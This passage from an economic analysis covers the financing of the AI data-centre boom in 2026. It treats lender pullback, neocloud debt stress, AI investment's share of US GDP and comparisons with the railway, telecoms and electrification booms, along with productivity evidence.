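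If sales fell by 30 percent, to about $57 billion, Anthropic would be $13 billion short before paying salaries. The $81.3 billion from its share sale would cover that shortfall for a while. But at least $400 billion more falls due in later years, and Anthropic states in its prospectus that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments.

A developer short of money would normally cut research first. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent serving customers. But cutting research would save little if Anthropic had already committed to paying for the computers.

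Some of the contracts include a right to withdraw. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic can leave a $45 billion deal with the data-centre company Nscale if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans for nearly 500,000. The right to withdraw protects Anthropic by moving the risk of delay to Nscale and its lenders.

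The suppliers are also exposed, because the contracts that reassure their investors depend on customers paying. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, up 73 percent in a year.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of investment in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing. This is good evidence that a developer can build far more than it could fund itself when lenders trust its growth. But Anthropic is an unusually easy case, because its sales then grew roughly ninefold in a year.

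### October 2026

Lenders became choosier in the autumn. Worldwide AI debt issuance fell 80 percent, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh, who draws on the Financial Times, Axios and the New York Times. One data-centre executive told the Financial Times that "it's much harder today to finance a data centre".

Less than a year earlier, Bloomberg's *AI Data Center Boom Sparks Fears of Glut Amid Lending Frenzy* (2025) described the opposite problem, in which a borrower wanted a loan for 150 percent of construction costs.

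The weaker borrowers suffered most:

- The yield on one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds rose above 15 percent, and bond prices implied a better than 60 percent chance that the company would miss its obligations. CoreWeave's chief executive called the moves irrational.
- SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, needs $174 billion to deliver on $430 billion of contracts, mostly with OpenAI. It had not finished a single data centre, and it put its share sale on hold.
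- Nebius, another neocloud, had raised perhaps 20 percent of the roughly $250 billion it needs for its planned capacity.

Most projects are not worth building if lenders demand a yield of 15 percent. A neocloud that borrows $8 billion towards a $10 billion data centre pays $560 million a year in interest at 7 percent and $1.2 billion at 15 percent. If demand for computing is the same in both cases and the data centre earns $1 billion a year before interest, the neocloud makes a profit of $440 million at the lower rate and a loss of $200 million at the higher one.

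The 80 percent fall may overstate the decline, because bond sales vary a lot from month to month and June may have been unusually busy. The hyperscalers also kept spending and hardly changed their 2026 guidance in October, and Anthropic completed its share sale in November. Money had become scarce for companies that needed new loans to finish what they had promised, but stronger companies could still raise it. That looks more like the start of a vendor shakeout among neoclouds than of an AI winter.

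Data-centre projects also faced obstacles other than lenders. At least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026, and the brokerage Bernstein thought only about 35 percent of the American pipeline was credible. A lender may turn down a project because the site has no electricity, and a refusal for that reason is weak evidence about demand for AI.

### What the central banks fear

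The European Central Bank and the Bank of England both warned in November that losses in one part of the financial system could spread to others, though neither predicted a crash.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. The ECB's review treats euro area banks as safe from large direct losses, but they have close links to investment funds and other lenders that are more exposed.

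Schmedders explains how lenders could pull back without anyone defaulting. Suppose a hyperscaler lowers its spending plans for next year. Investors mark down its shares, the bonds of the vehicles that build for it, the loans of the neoclouds that rent to it and the shares of the companies that sell it chips. A pension fund that held all four to diversify now has losses on each, and declines to lend to the next data centre, even if its builder has no connection with the hyperscaler. A writer for the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business makes a similar point. He finds ordinary debt at the five largest cloud companies manageable, and thinks the greater risk lies in investments that are legally separate but depend on the same demand.

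The Bank of England found that this autumn's swings in AI shares had only limited effects on other markets. This suggests the financial system can cope with shocks of that size, but it is weaker evidence about a larger shock, which might force funds to sell government bonds and other unrelated assets to raise cash.

AI's many sources of money are therefore less independent than they look. In 1990, a researcher who lost a Defense grant could apply to another agency with its own budget. In 2026, a data-centre builder whose bond sale fails may find that banks, private-credit funds and share buyers are also holding back, because they are all reacting to the same hyperscaler's results.

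### The telecoms precedent

Past AI busts offer little guidance on debt because the field had so little of it. When a government ends a grant, a laboratory closes, but no lenders go unpaid. The telecommunications boom of 1996 to 2002 is a closer match to the current AI boom.

After Congress opened American telephone markets to more competition in 1996, new carriers borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. They expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent carriers money to buy their equipment, so their sales overstated demand. When lenders lost confidence, carriers that needed new loans to repay old ones failed. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom that July, while most of the fibre lay unused.

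SB Energy and the neoclouds look much like those carriers. They have large contracts, large debts and few finished assets, and some have help from a supplier. The hyperscalers are different because they could have used profits from their other businesses to pay for most of what they have built.

Customers are using today's AI chips as fast as companies can install them, whereas the carriers built fibre far ahead of demand. That makes lending less risky now, but the chips' short life makes it riskier. Fibre lasts for decades, so whoever bought it cheaply in 2002 could wait for traffic to catch up, while a lender who repossesses fast-ageing chips has to find a customer quickly.

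PIMCO calls the telecoms parallel "useful, but incomplete", which seems right, though as a large lender to AI projects it has an interest in calling the parallel incomplete. Warren and Gildea (2026) report in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* that three in four of some 200 booms that needed a physical build-out ended in a bust. They think AI resembles those busts in two ways, because investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI and outsiders are funding the construction, often with debt. Unlike in those busts, they do not see AI companies building ahead of paying customers.

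### Does the revenue cover the cost?

Whether AI lacks that trait depends on how its revenue compares with its costs, and experts' estimates differ widely. Warren and Gildea, of the newsletter Exponential View, estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Schmedders reports that the research firm Gartner projects AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-centre owners need.

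Both estimates can be right because they cover different data centres and use different standards. The first covers data centres running today, and the second includes planned ones. Gartner's standard is enough revenue to cover costs and give owners a decent return. If a data centre costs $100 million a year, its owner wants a profit of $30 million and its revenue is $110 million, then revenue covers 110 percent of the cost but falls $20 million short of Gartner's standard.

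By Exponential View's own figures, the comfortable margin could disappear quickly. Revenue has to grow 64 percent a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. If today's yearly cost is 100, revenue is 143, and two years of 64 percent growth would bring it to about 385. If "cover" means breaking even, the yearly cost must also be about 385 by then, nearly four times what it is now.

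| Yearly growth in revenue | Revenue after two years (today's cost = 100) | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 143 | 37% |
| 30% | 242 | 63% |
| 64% | 385 | 100% |
| 100% | 572 | 149% |

Growth of 30 percent would delight the owners of most businesses, but here it would leave more than a third of the cost uncovered.

Recent growth is close to what the owners need. In the third quarter, sales grew 39 percent at Amazon's cloud business, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google Cloud. The average, weighted by size, is about 56 percent. The AI part of these businesses has probably grown faster than the rest. But Amazon forecasts that its cloud business will grow only a little over 40 percent a year in 2027 and 2028.

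Another weakness of the 143 percent estimate is that it presumably counts what OpenAI pays for computing with its investors' money. A stricter estimate, counting only computing that the final users had paid for, would be lower.

Gartner's gap has the opposite weakness, because it would appear only if companies built everything in the projection. They can still cancel orders for chips that haven't arrived, and many of the planned American data centres may never get electricity. Spread evenly over five years, $4.9 trillion is nearly $1 trillion a year, more than the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. Lenders would probably notice long before the gap grew that large, and the October tightening may be an early example.

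Exponential View's estimate is more useful to someone lending against a data centre that is full today, but the 64 percent figure matters far more to a lender financing a project that opens in 2028.

### If outside money stopped

If lenders and share buyers stopped funding the four largest companies, each would have to rely on the cash it earned. Based on third-quarter figures, Amazon would have to cut capital spending by $33.5 billion a quarter, Alphabet by $9.1 billion and Meta by $2.1 billion, while Microsoft would not have to cut. The four companies' combined capital spending would fall by 21 percent, from $210 billion to about $165 billion.

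That drop would be a shock to chip makers, but the four companies would still be spending only slightly less than they did in the second quarter of 2026, and about 45 percent more than a year before that. The estimate ignores dividends and debt repayments, which would lower it, and the companies' cash reserves, which would raise it. In the early 1990s, by contrast, losing the main funder would have removed about half or more of American AI research.

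Plans for 2027 are more vulnerable. Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend a trillion dollars that year. At the third quarter's rate, their operations generate about $736 billion in cash a year, so they would need to find another $264 billion. If that cash grew by 29 percent, as Amazon's did, the shortfall would be about $50 billion. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on whether cloud sales keep growing, and those sales depend partly on customers like OpenAI, which could not last long without outside money.

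The companies will soon have to commit to their spending for 2027. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect much higher spending that year. Meta expects to "continue investing aggressively", but in October it put off giving a figure.

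## How much of the economy rests on the boom

Cuts to the 2027 budgets would also affect people with no money in AI, because AI spending is now large enough to move national output. In the 1980s the AI market was so small that its complete loss would not have been detectable in the national accounts. American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, was about $4.3 trillion in 1985. Even the doubtful figure of $1 billion for that year's AI market was only about 0.02 percent of GDP, and INPUT's $115 million was less than 0.003 percent.

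### From half a percent to five percent

The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to decide what to count. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, gives three shares for the United States in 2025. Data centres and their equipment came to 0.5 percent of GDP. Adding factories for chips and other electronics brought the total to 1 percent. All business investment in computers and software came to 5 percent, above its peak in the dot-com boom, but that figure includes spending unrelated to AI, such as office laptops and payroll software.

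Spending has since risen steeply. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) finds that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle totaled $381 billion in 2025, or 1.2 percent of American GDP, and puts the 2026 total at $755 billion, or 2.4 percent. These percentages are too high in one respect, because they divide the companies' worldwide spending by American GDP alone. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of hyperscalers' capital spending takes place in the United States, which would lower the 2026 share to 1.7 percent. The totals also include some warehouses and offices but leave out the neoclouds.

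The research firm TS Lombard estimates that AI investment will equal about 2 percent of U.S. GDP in 2026, assuming the United States accounts for more than 80 percent of an $800 billion world total (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). Two percent is a reasonable working figure for 2026 and is about a hundred times the highest estimate for 1985.

### Comparing it with the railways

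Many articles describe the AI build-out as larger than the railway boom. They usually rely on *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), which projects $10.3 trillion of American investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. The paper's March draft had 2.8 percent. The increase seems to come from counting money that companies will spend by 2032 on data centres they finish later.

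The next table compares Van Nieuwerburgh's averages for earlier booms with the peaks given by Wachter and Wachter, by Parekh, and by the venture investor Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*

| Share of US GDP | Van Nieuwerburgh, average | Parekh, peak | Tunguz, peak | Wachter and Wachter, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–90) | 2.2% | 6.0% (1870) | – |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–25) | 0.5% | – | – |
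| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–73) | – | 2.0% (1964) | – |
| Telecoms | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.1% | 1.2% (2000) | 1.5% |

These figures can't all measure the same thing, because Parekh's peaks for railways and electrification are lower than Van Nieuwerburgh's averages. Parekh also lists AI's "peak" as 3.6 percent, which matches Van Nieuwerburgh's projected average. Tunguz puts AI at 1.6 percent in 2024, based on $500 billion of spending, but the five largest spenders invested $226 billion that year.

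The investment firm Vanguard uses another measure, which must be the change in investment's share of GDP since each boom began, because the line for AI on its chart starts at zero and briefly turns negative. Railway investment rose by about 1.3 percentage points of GDP in five years, telecom investment rose by 1.2 in slightly more than five, and AI investment has risen by 1.1 in less than four.

As a share of GDP, AI investment in 2026 is clearly above the telecoms peak but roughly level with the railways' average over 25 years. It will exceed the railways by a wide margin only if companies build most of what they have planned. Bernstein estimates that 35 percent of the pipeline is credible. If that share applied to Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, the projected average would fall from 3.6 to about 1.3 percent of GDP.

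### What an imported chip adds

AI investment's share of GDP overstates its contribution to output because much of the equipment comes from abroad. Economists calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports, which cancels out the spending on imported equipment.

Suppose a company builds a data centre in Ohio for $100 million. It spends $70 million on servers made in Taiwan and $30 million on American builders and materials.

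1. Investment rises by $100 million.
2. Imports rise by $70 million.
3. GDP rises by $30 million.

The subtraction removes $70 million that was counted as investment but produced outside the United States. It doesn't mean that the servers harm the American economy. If the company cancels the project, American output falls by $30 million and Taiwan loses most of the other $70 million.

AI investment's contribution to growth depends on how much that investment changes from one year to the next. Suppose American output is $30 trillion, AI investment has risen from $400 billion to $700 billion, and 70 percent of the increase was spent on imports. The extra $300 billion adds 1 percentage point to growth before imports are subtracted and 0.3 points after. If the economy grew by 2 percent, AI accounts for half of that growth by the first method and 15 percent by the second.

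| AI investment the following year | Effect on growth before import correction | After import correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to $1,000 billion | +1.0 point | +0.3 points |
| Stays at $700 billion | None | None |
| Falls back to $400 billion | −1.0 point | −0.3 points |

Spending can therefore stay at a record level without adding to growth. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies will spend $1,090 billion in 2027, $335 billion more than in 2026. That increase would be smaller than the $374 billion increase in 2026, so AI investment could contribute less to growth in 2027 even if none of the companies cuts its spending.

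Countries that export AI equipment also depend on the boom. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). The imports subtracted in the American accounts count as output in the countries that sell them.

### A fifth of growth or all of it

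Estimates of AI's contribution to growth differ even for the same quarter. Wachter and Wachter attribute about one-fifth of American growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 to AI investment, while Van Nieuwerburgh attributes essentially all of it. The first estimate uses growth over the whole year to that quarter, so AI contributed about 0.4 points of 2.2 percent growth. The second probably uses growth since the previous quarter. The same 0.4 points would be nearly all of 0.5 percent growth, so AI's share can look much larger when it is measured against a single weak quarter.

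Estimates also depend on what is counted. Aldasoro and colleagues find that data centres and chip factories added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over three years, while all IT investment accounted for almost half of growth in recent quarters. They warn that the first figure may be too high because some of the equipment is imported. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) mentions estimates of "around 1%" for 2025, presumably meaning one percentage point, which would be more than twice the 0.4-point average.

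The most careful estimate for 2026, from *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), is that data-centre investment has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent in total, which is among the smallest estimates. Furman, a former White House economist, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the present with a world without the build-out. The effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad and the extra demand has pushed up interest rates, which holds back house-building. The estimate leaves out any gains in productivity, and Furman stresses that it comes from just one model.

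A rough calculation gives a similar answer. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five companies' spending rose from 0.6 percent of American GDP in 2022 to 2.4 percent in 2026, an increase of 1.8 points. If 70 percent of that increase was spent in the United States, the domestic part is about 1.3 points. Equipment makes up about three-quarters of a data centre's cost, so if all of it were imported, a quarter of the 1.3 points would remain, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. The close match is partly luck, because some equipment is American and the calculation ignores interest rates. But the calculation shows how an investment boom worth 2 percent of GDP can add so little to output.

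### Spending from share gains

AI also affects the economy through share prices. People tend to spend more when their savings grow, even if they don't sell any shares. Furman finds that the stock-market boom roughly doubles the effect of the build-out, to 0.6 percent of GDP. Together, the build-out and the stock-market boom have lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, or about half a million people in a labour force of roughly 170 million.

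Suppose a couple's retirement fund grows from $500,000 to $600,000, and they spend 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar. They spend an extra $3,000 a year on restaurants, holidays and a new kitchen. Most of this goes to American businesses, so subtracting imports removes a smaller share of it than of spending on chips. If the fund falls back to $500,000, those businesses lose the $3,000, even if every data centre stays open.

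According to the Bivens briefing for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, an AI bust would affect the economy mainly through the same two effects. It also lists fragile financing as something that could amplify the damage but is much harder to measure.

### The share-price fall of 2026

AI shares began to slide in June. Veiga (2026) reported in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* that Amazon and Alphabet fell about 5 percent in one day and chip makers led the market down the next. By mid-November, companies linked to data centres had lost $4.2 trillion of market value, according to EconoTimes' *Data-Center-Linked Stocks Lose $4.2 Trillion in Market Value Since June* (2026).

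The $4.2 trillion figure is plausible, but it covers only suppliers in manufacturing, utilities and mining, not all AI shares. The same group had gained $9.4 trillion over the previous twelve months, and the fall erased about 45 percent of that. Investors who had owned the whole group since mid-2025 were still well ahead, unlike those who bought in June. The total is consistent with large falls at individual suppliers. Corning, which makes fibre-optic products, and Comfort Systems USA, which installs cooling equipment, had each dropped about 50 percent from their peaks. Schmedders gives the same figure, probably from the same calculation, and notes that AI shares rallied at the end of November.

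If households spend 3 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, a loss of $4.2 trillion would reduce their spending by $126 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of American GDP. The actual effect is probably smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares and households may not have begun to spend gains that lasted only a few months.

So far the fall has not led companies to spend less on AI. At the end of October, the four largest spenders' plans for 2026 were at least as high as the $720 billion maximum announced by June. The wider economy also held up. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that in December the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 2.9 to 3.2 percent. But the OECD based the increase on good results in the third quarter, before the worst of the autumn's losses. It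 also found that many households were using their savings to maintain their spending, which leaves them with less money in reserve if shares drop again.

It is too early to tell how the fall has affected hiring, since employers usually react more slowly than investors. The OECD sees no evidence that AI adoption has reduced overall employment, but that finding concerns jobs lost to automation, not layoffs at suppliers that have run out of orders.

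### What a deeper fall might cost

The OECD has also modelled a worse outcome, which it doesn't expect. AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026) attributes this outcome to "an AI-driven market crash" in its headline, but the scenario also assumes that energy prices stay high, so the result doesn't show how much damage a fall in AI shares would do by itself. *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (2026) ("What AI risks does the global economy face?"), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the fullest account of the assumptions and includes a scenario from Ana Galvao, an analyst at Bloomberg.

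| Scenario | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Energy stays expensive, shares fall further worldwide and investors demand more for taking risks | World growth is 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028 |
| Bloomberg | American shares fall 20 percent, uncertainty jumps, weaker borrowers pay more and data-centre investment pauses | World output is 1.3 percent lower in the first year, and American growth almost stops |
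| Furman | The data-centre boom ends and AI share gains disappear | American output is about 0.6 percent lower |

The OECD expects the world economy to grow 3.3 percent in both 2027 and 2028. In its bad scenario, growth would still be 2.6 and 2.7 percent in those years, leaving world output about 1.3 percent below the forecast by the end of 2028. Bloomberg's scenario produces a loss of that size within a year, and Galvao thinks it could be larger if banks ran into trouble. Furman's result is milder partly because it subtracts only what the boom has added, while Bloomberg's scenario also makes borrowing harder for companies that have nothing to do with AI.

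The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warned, without giving a figure, that investment could decline and markets could fall abruptly if investors lowered their expectations of AI profits. It added that this could happen even if AI made the economy more productive, because competition might keep sellers from charging much more than their costs.

Official bodies have differed in tone about how far shares might fall. The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists* reports that the IMF judged any overvaluation to be smaller than before the dot-com bust, because today's companies have stronger earnings. In November the ECB drew parallels with the dot-com bubble and suggested that a wave of large share sales could signal late-stage exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

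Past booms suggest that the amount invested is a poor guide to the economic damage when a boom ends. Aldasoro and colleagues compared six booms, including Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining in the 2000s. On average, growth was more than 1 percentage point lower in the year after a boom than during it. The largest slowdown followed the American dot-com boom, although the Japanese and Australian booms were much larger relative to their economies. Losses on shares are a likely reason, and Furman sees such losses as the main risk today.

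### Would a government step in?

AI is now a large enough part of the economy that governments would have a reason to intervene in a bust. They had no such reason in the 1980s, when the failure of Symbolics posed no threat to national growth. A bust that almost stopped growth would worry any American administration, so some investors may expect a rescue.

But governments can rescue an economy without rescuing the companies that caused the trouble. After the dot-com crash, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates repeatedly in 2001, yet Global Crossing and WorldCom still went bankrupt. Lower rates after an AI bust would help people buy houses and ordinary businesses borrow, but they would not bring back a neocloud's customers.

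Governments may also have less room to act now. According to Xinhua, the OECD projects inflation of 3.9 percent in the G20 countries in 2026 and 3.7 percent in 2027, and says public finances are already stretched. In the OECD's bad scenario, expensive energy would keep inflation up while falling share prices weakened demand, so central banks might hesitate to cut rates.

The case that a bigger boom makes for a more harmful bust is stronger. Even the mildest of the three scenarios would cost the United States about $190 billion of output a year, which is about 60 times the highest estimate of the 1985 AI market, adjusted for inflation. Builders, restaurant staff and workers in Asian chip factories would be among those who lost income, and few of them could have been affected by the failure of an expert-system vendor.

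A government would have most reason to help AI companies directly if their failure threatened banks, as the failure of railways once did. Railway builders borrowed heavily until investors would buy no more of their bonds. According to EconoFact, many railways then went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, and the panic of 1873 followed. The ECB found that euro area banks have little direct exposure to AI, which is good for depositors but makes a rescue of data-centre builders less likely.

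## Whether a general technology pays off in time

Optimists answer the worry about a costly bust by arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that keeps improving, like steam power or electricity. They expect demand for it to grow every decade, whatever happens to share prices. The comparison with electricity is fair, but it should worry anyone who has lent money for a data centre, because American factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electric motors.

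### Three criteria

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the usual definition of a general-purpose technology in the 1990s. Such a technology spreads to most sectors, improves over time, and makes it easier for its users to invent products and methods of their own. Much of the delay before the technology pays off occurs because users have to come up with these inventions. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) quotes the two economists' remark that most such technologies open up "new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions".

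Expert systems did poorly on the first two criteria because each new use needed new rules, and better rules for one task did not improve any other. They did best on the third. DuPont's employees used expert-system shells to create about 200 programs, though each covered only a narrow job.

Language models meet all three much better. They need no new rules for a new use, a new version tends to do many tasks better, and customers build products on them, as Cursor did for programmers and Spellbook for lawyers.

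However, meeting the criteria does not make a technology exceptional. David and Wright point out that economists' lists of general-purpose technologies already include the waterwheel, the laser and the factory system, and they suspect that history has been too short for so many revolutions. Particular versions of a general-purpose technology can also become obsolete. EconoFact notes that railways made many canals redundant and says the same could happen to today's language models.

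### Motors in the basement

Thomas Edison built power stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and two years later the first electric motors were driving factory machinery, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Factories then adopted electric motors slowly.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving American factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% |
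| 1900 | Less than 5% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

The first and last rows draw on Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), and the 1919 figure comes from David and Wright. The 1900 figure appears in Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which Pethokoukis quotes at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023). David used this history to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. He pointed out that people in 1900 were as far in time from the first light bulbs and power stations as he was from the first memory chips and microprocessors.

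In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft on each floor that ran the floor's full length. Belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, which had to stand in rows beside it. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

The first electric factories kept nearly all of this. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement next to the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but its layout stayed the same. By Devine's estimate, energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so halving a factory's energy bill would have cut its total costs by at most 1.5 percent.

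The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then place the machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through the building once instead of going back and forth. They could shut down one department without stopping the rest. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. Moving materials accounted for more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill, so owners could save far more on this than on fuel.

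David's main explanation for the delay was that owners would have lost money by scrapping factories that still worked. Suppose an old steam mill makes a roll of cloth for $10 in wages, fuel and cotton. A new electric mill could make it for $8, but paying for the building and machines would add $3 a roll, for a total of $11. Keeping the old mill is therefore cheaper. Once it wears out, replacing it with a new steam mill would also add $3 a roll, so steam would cost $13 and electricity would still cost $11. The owner switches to electricity only then, even if good motors have been on sale for twenty years.

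*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) tested such explanations on records of individual factories in North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that didn't. Damron compared each cotton mill with its own past, so the result for those mills does not just reflect better mills buying motors. Corporations switched more often than partnerships and single owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also helped, but only within about 30 kilometres.

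The productivity gains were large when they came. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. An index in Devine's paper shows that factory output per unit of capital fell from 100 in 1879 to 49 in 1919, then recovered to 75 by 1929. Much of that capital had nothing to do with electricity, but an investor who expected electric power to raise returns quickly would have waited a long time.

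Damron cites estimates that electrification accounted for only a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity during the 1920s. David and Wright stress another cause, the end of mass immigration from Europe. Industrial wages afterward were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had to get more out of each worker. Cheap power from large central stations also arrived late, mostly after 1914. The length of the lag therefore depended partly on events that had little to do with motors, and another technology need not take as long.

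### The J-curve

Companies that reorganise around a new technology spend money on things that statisticians mostly don't count as investment. They count a new server, for example, but usually not three months of staff time redesigning how the company handles insurance claims, although the new method may be worth more than the server.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how a new general technology distorts measured productivity growth. At first, companies use staff to build know-how that nobody counts as output, so measured growth is too low. Later, that know-how helps them produce more, but nobody counts it as an input, so measured growth is too high. On a chart, the error dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

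Suppose a company uses $10 million of staff and other inputs a year and sells $10 million of services. In its second year, a tenth of its staff stop serving customers and redesign the work around AI. Sales fall to $9 million, but those staff create know-how worth $1 million that should last five years. In the third year, they return to their normal jobs and sales rise to $11 million.

| Year | Sales | Know-how created | Know-how used up | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
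|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | $9m | $1m | – | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | $11m | – | $0.2m | 110 | 108 |

The corrected column counts the know-how as output when the staff create it and as an input when it wears out, as an accountant would treat a machine. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 22 percent, while corrected productivity doesn't change at first and then rises by 8 percent.

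Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to American data and found that productivity was 11.3 percent higher at the end of 2004, and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017, when they counted know-how related to research, software and computer hardware. The difference between the adjusted and unadjusted figures grew by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is significant but too small to hide a large boom. They found only a small, growing effect from AI, but they wrote before language models were a business.

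The J-curve is a convenient argument for anyone selling AI, because weak productivity figures fit both a technology in its early years and one that doesn't work. To tell the two apart, an investor would need to see whether customers are paying for training and reorganisation. A company that has only bought chatbot subscriptions hasn't built the unmeasured know-how that could raise its productivity later.

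### From a faster task to national output

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, contains the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on the economy. Acemoglu estimated that AI could help with about 20 percent of the work in the American economy, and that companies would find it profitable to use for 23 percent of that within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. He put the average saving on this 4.6 percent at about 14 percent of its cost, so AI would raise productivity by about 0.66 percent in total over the decade.

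Acemoglu's inputs are now out of date. His figure for savings came from experiments with models from 2022 and 2023. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has since fallen about 13-fold a year. If companies found AI profitable for 60 percent of the work it can help with, and saved twice as much on that work, the same calculation would give a productivity gain of 3.4 percent over the decade. His method also leaves out new scientific discoveries, which may matter more than cheaper office work.

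Studies of particular tasks have mostly found much larger gains, with some exceptions. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14 percent on average, and by 34 percent for the least experienced. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. In a follow-up in early 2026, METR estimated that AI reduced the time programmers from the first trial spent on tasks by about 18 percent. METR doubted this estimate, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks where it helped most, so the true saving was probably larger.

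A large time saving on some tasks can become a small productivity gain for a whole company. Suppose tasks that fill a fifth of an employee's week take a quarter less time with AI, which saves 5 percent of the week. If 40 percent of a company's employees use AI this way, the company saves 2 percent of its working time. If they spend half of the saved time on useful extra work, output per hour rises by about 1 percent, which few managers would notice.

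Studies of companies have found similarly modest effects. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent reported that AI had no effect on their company's productivity over the previous three years, and the executives expected an average gain of 1.4 percent over the next three. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a study of more than 12,000 European companies, is more encouraging. It estimates that adopting AI and related data tools raised output per worker by 4 percent on average, with larger gains at companies that also spent on training and software, as the J-curve would predict. Both studies cover years when models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so neither measures what current models can do.

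American productivity has been growing well, but the quarterly figures vary too much to be strong evidence about AI. Newsroom America reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Its *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the first official estimate for the third quarter, 3.6 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this in December to 4.9 percent, the fastest growth since 2020. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.4 percent. If the second-quarter figure still holds, growth must have averaged only about 1.7 percent, at an annual rate, across the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026.

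The December revision alone raised the level of productivity by about 0.3 percent, nearly half the gain Acemoglu expected from AI over ten years. Quarterly figures therefore can't confirm or refute an estimate that small.

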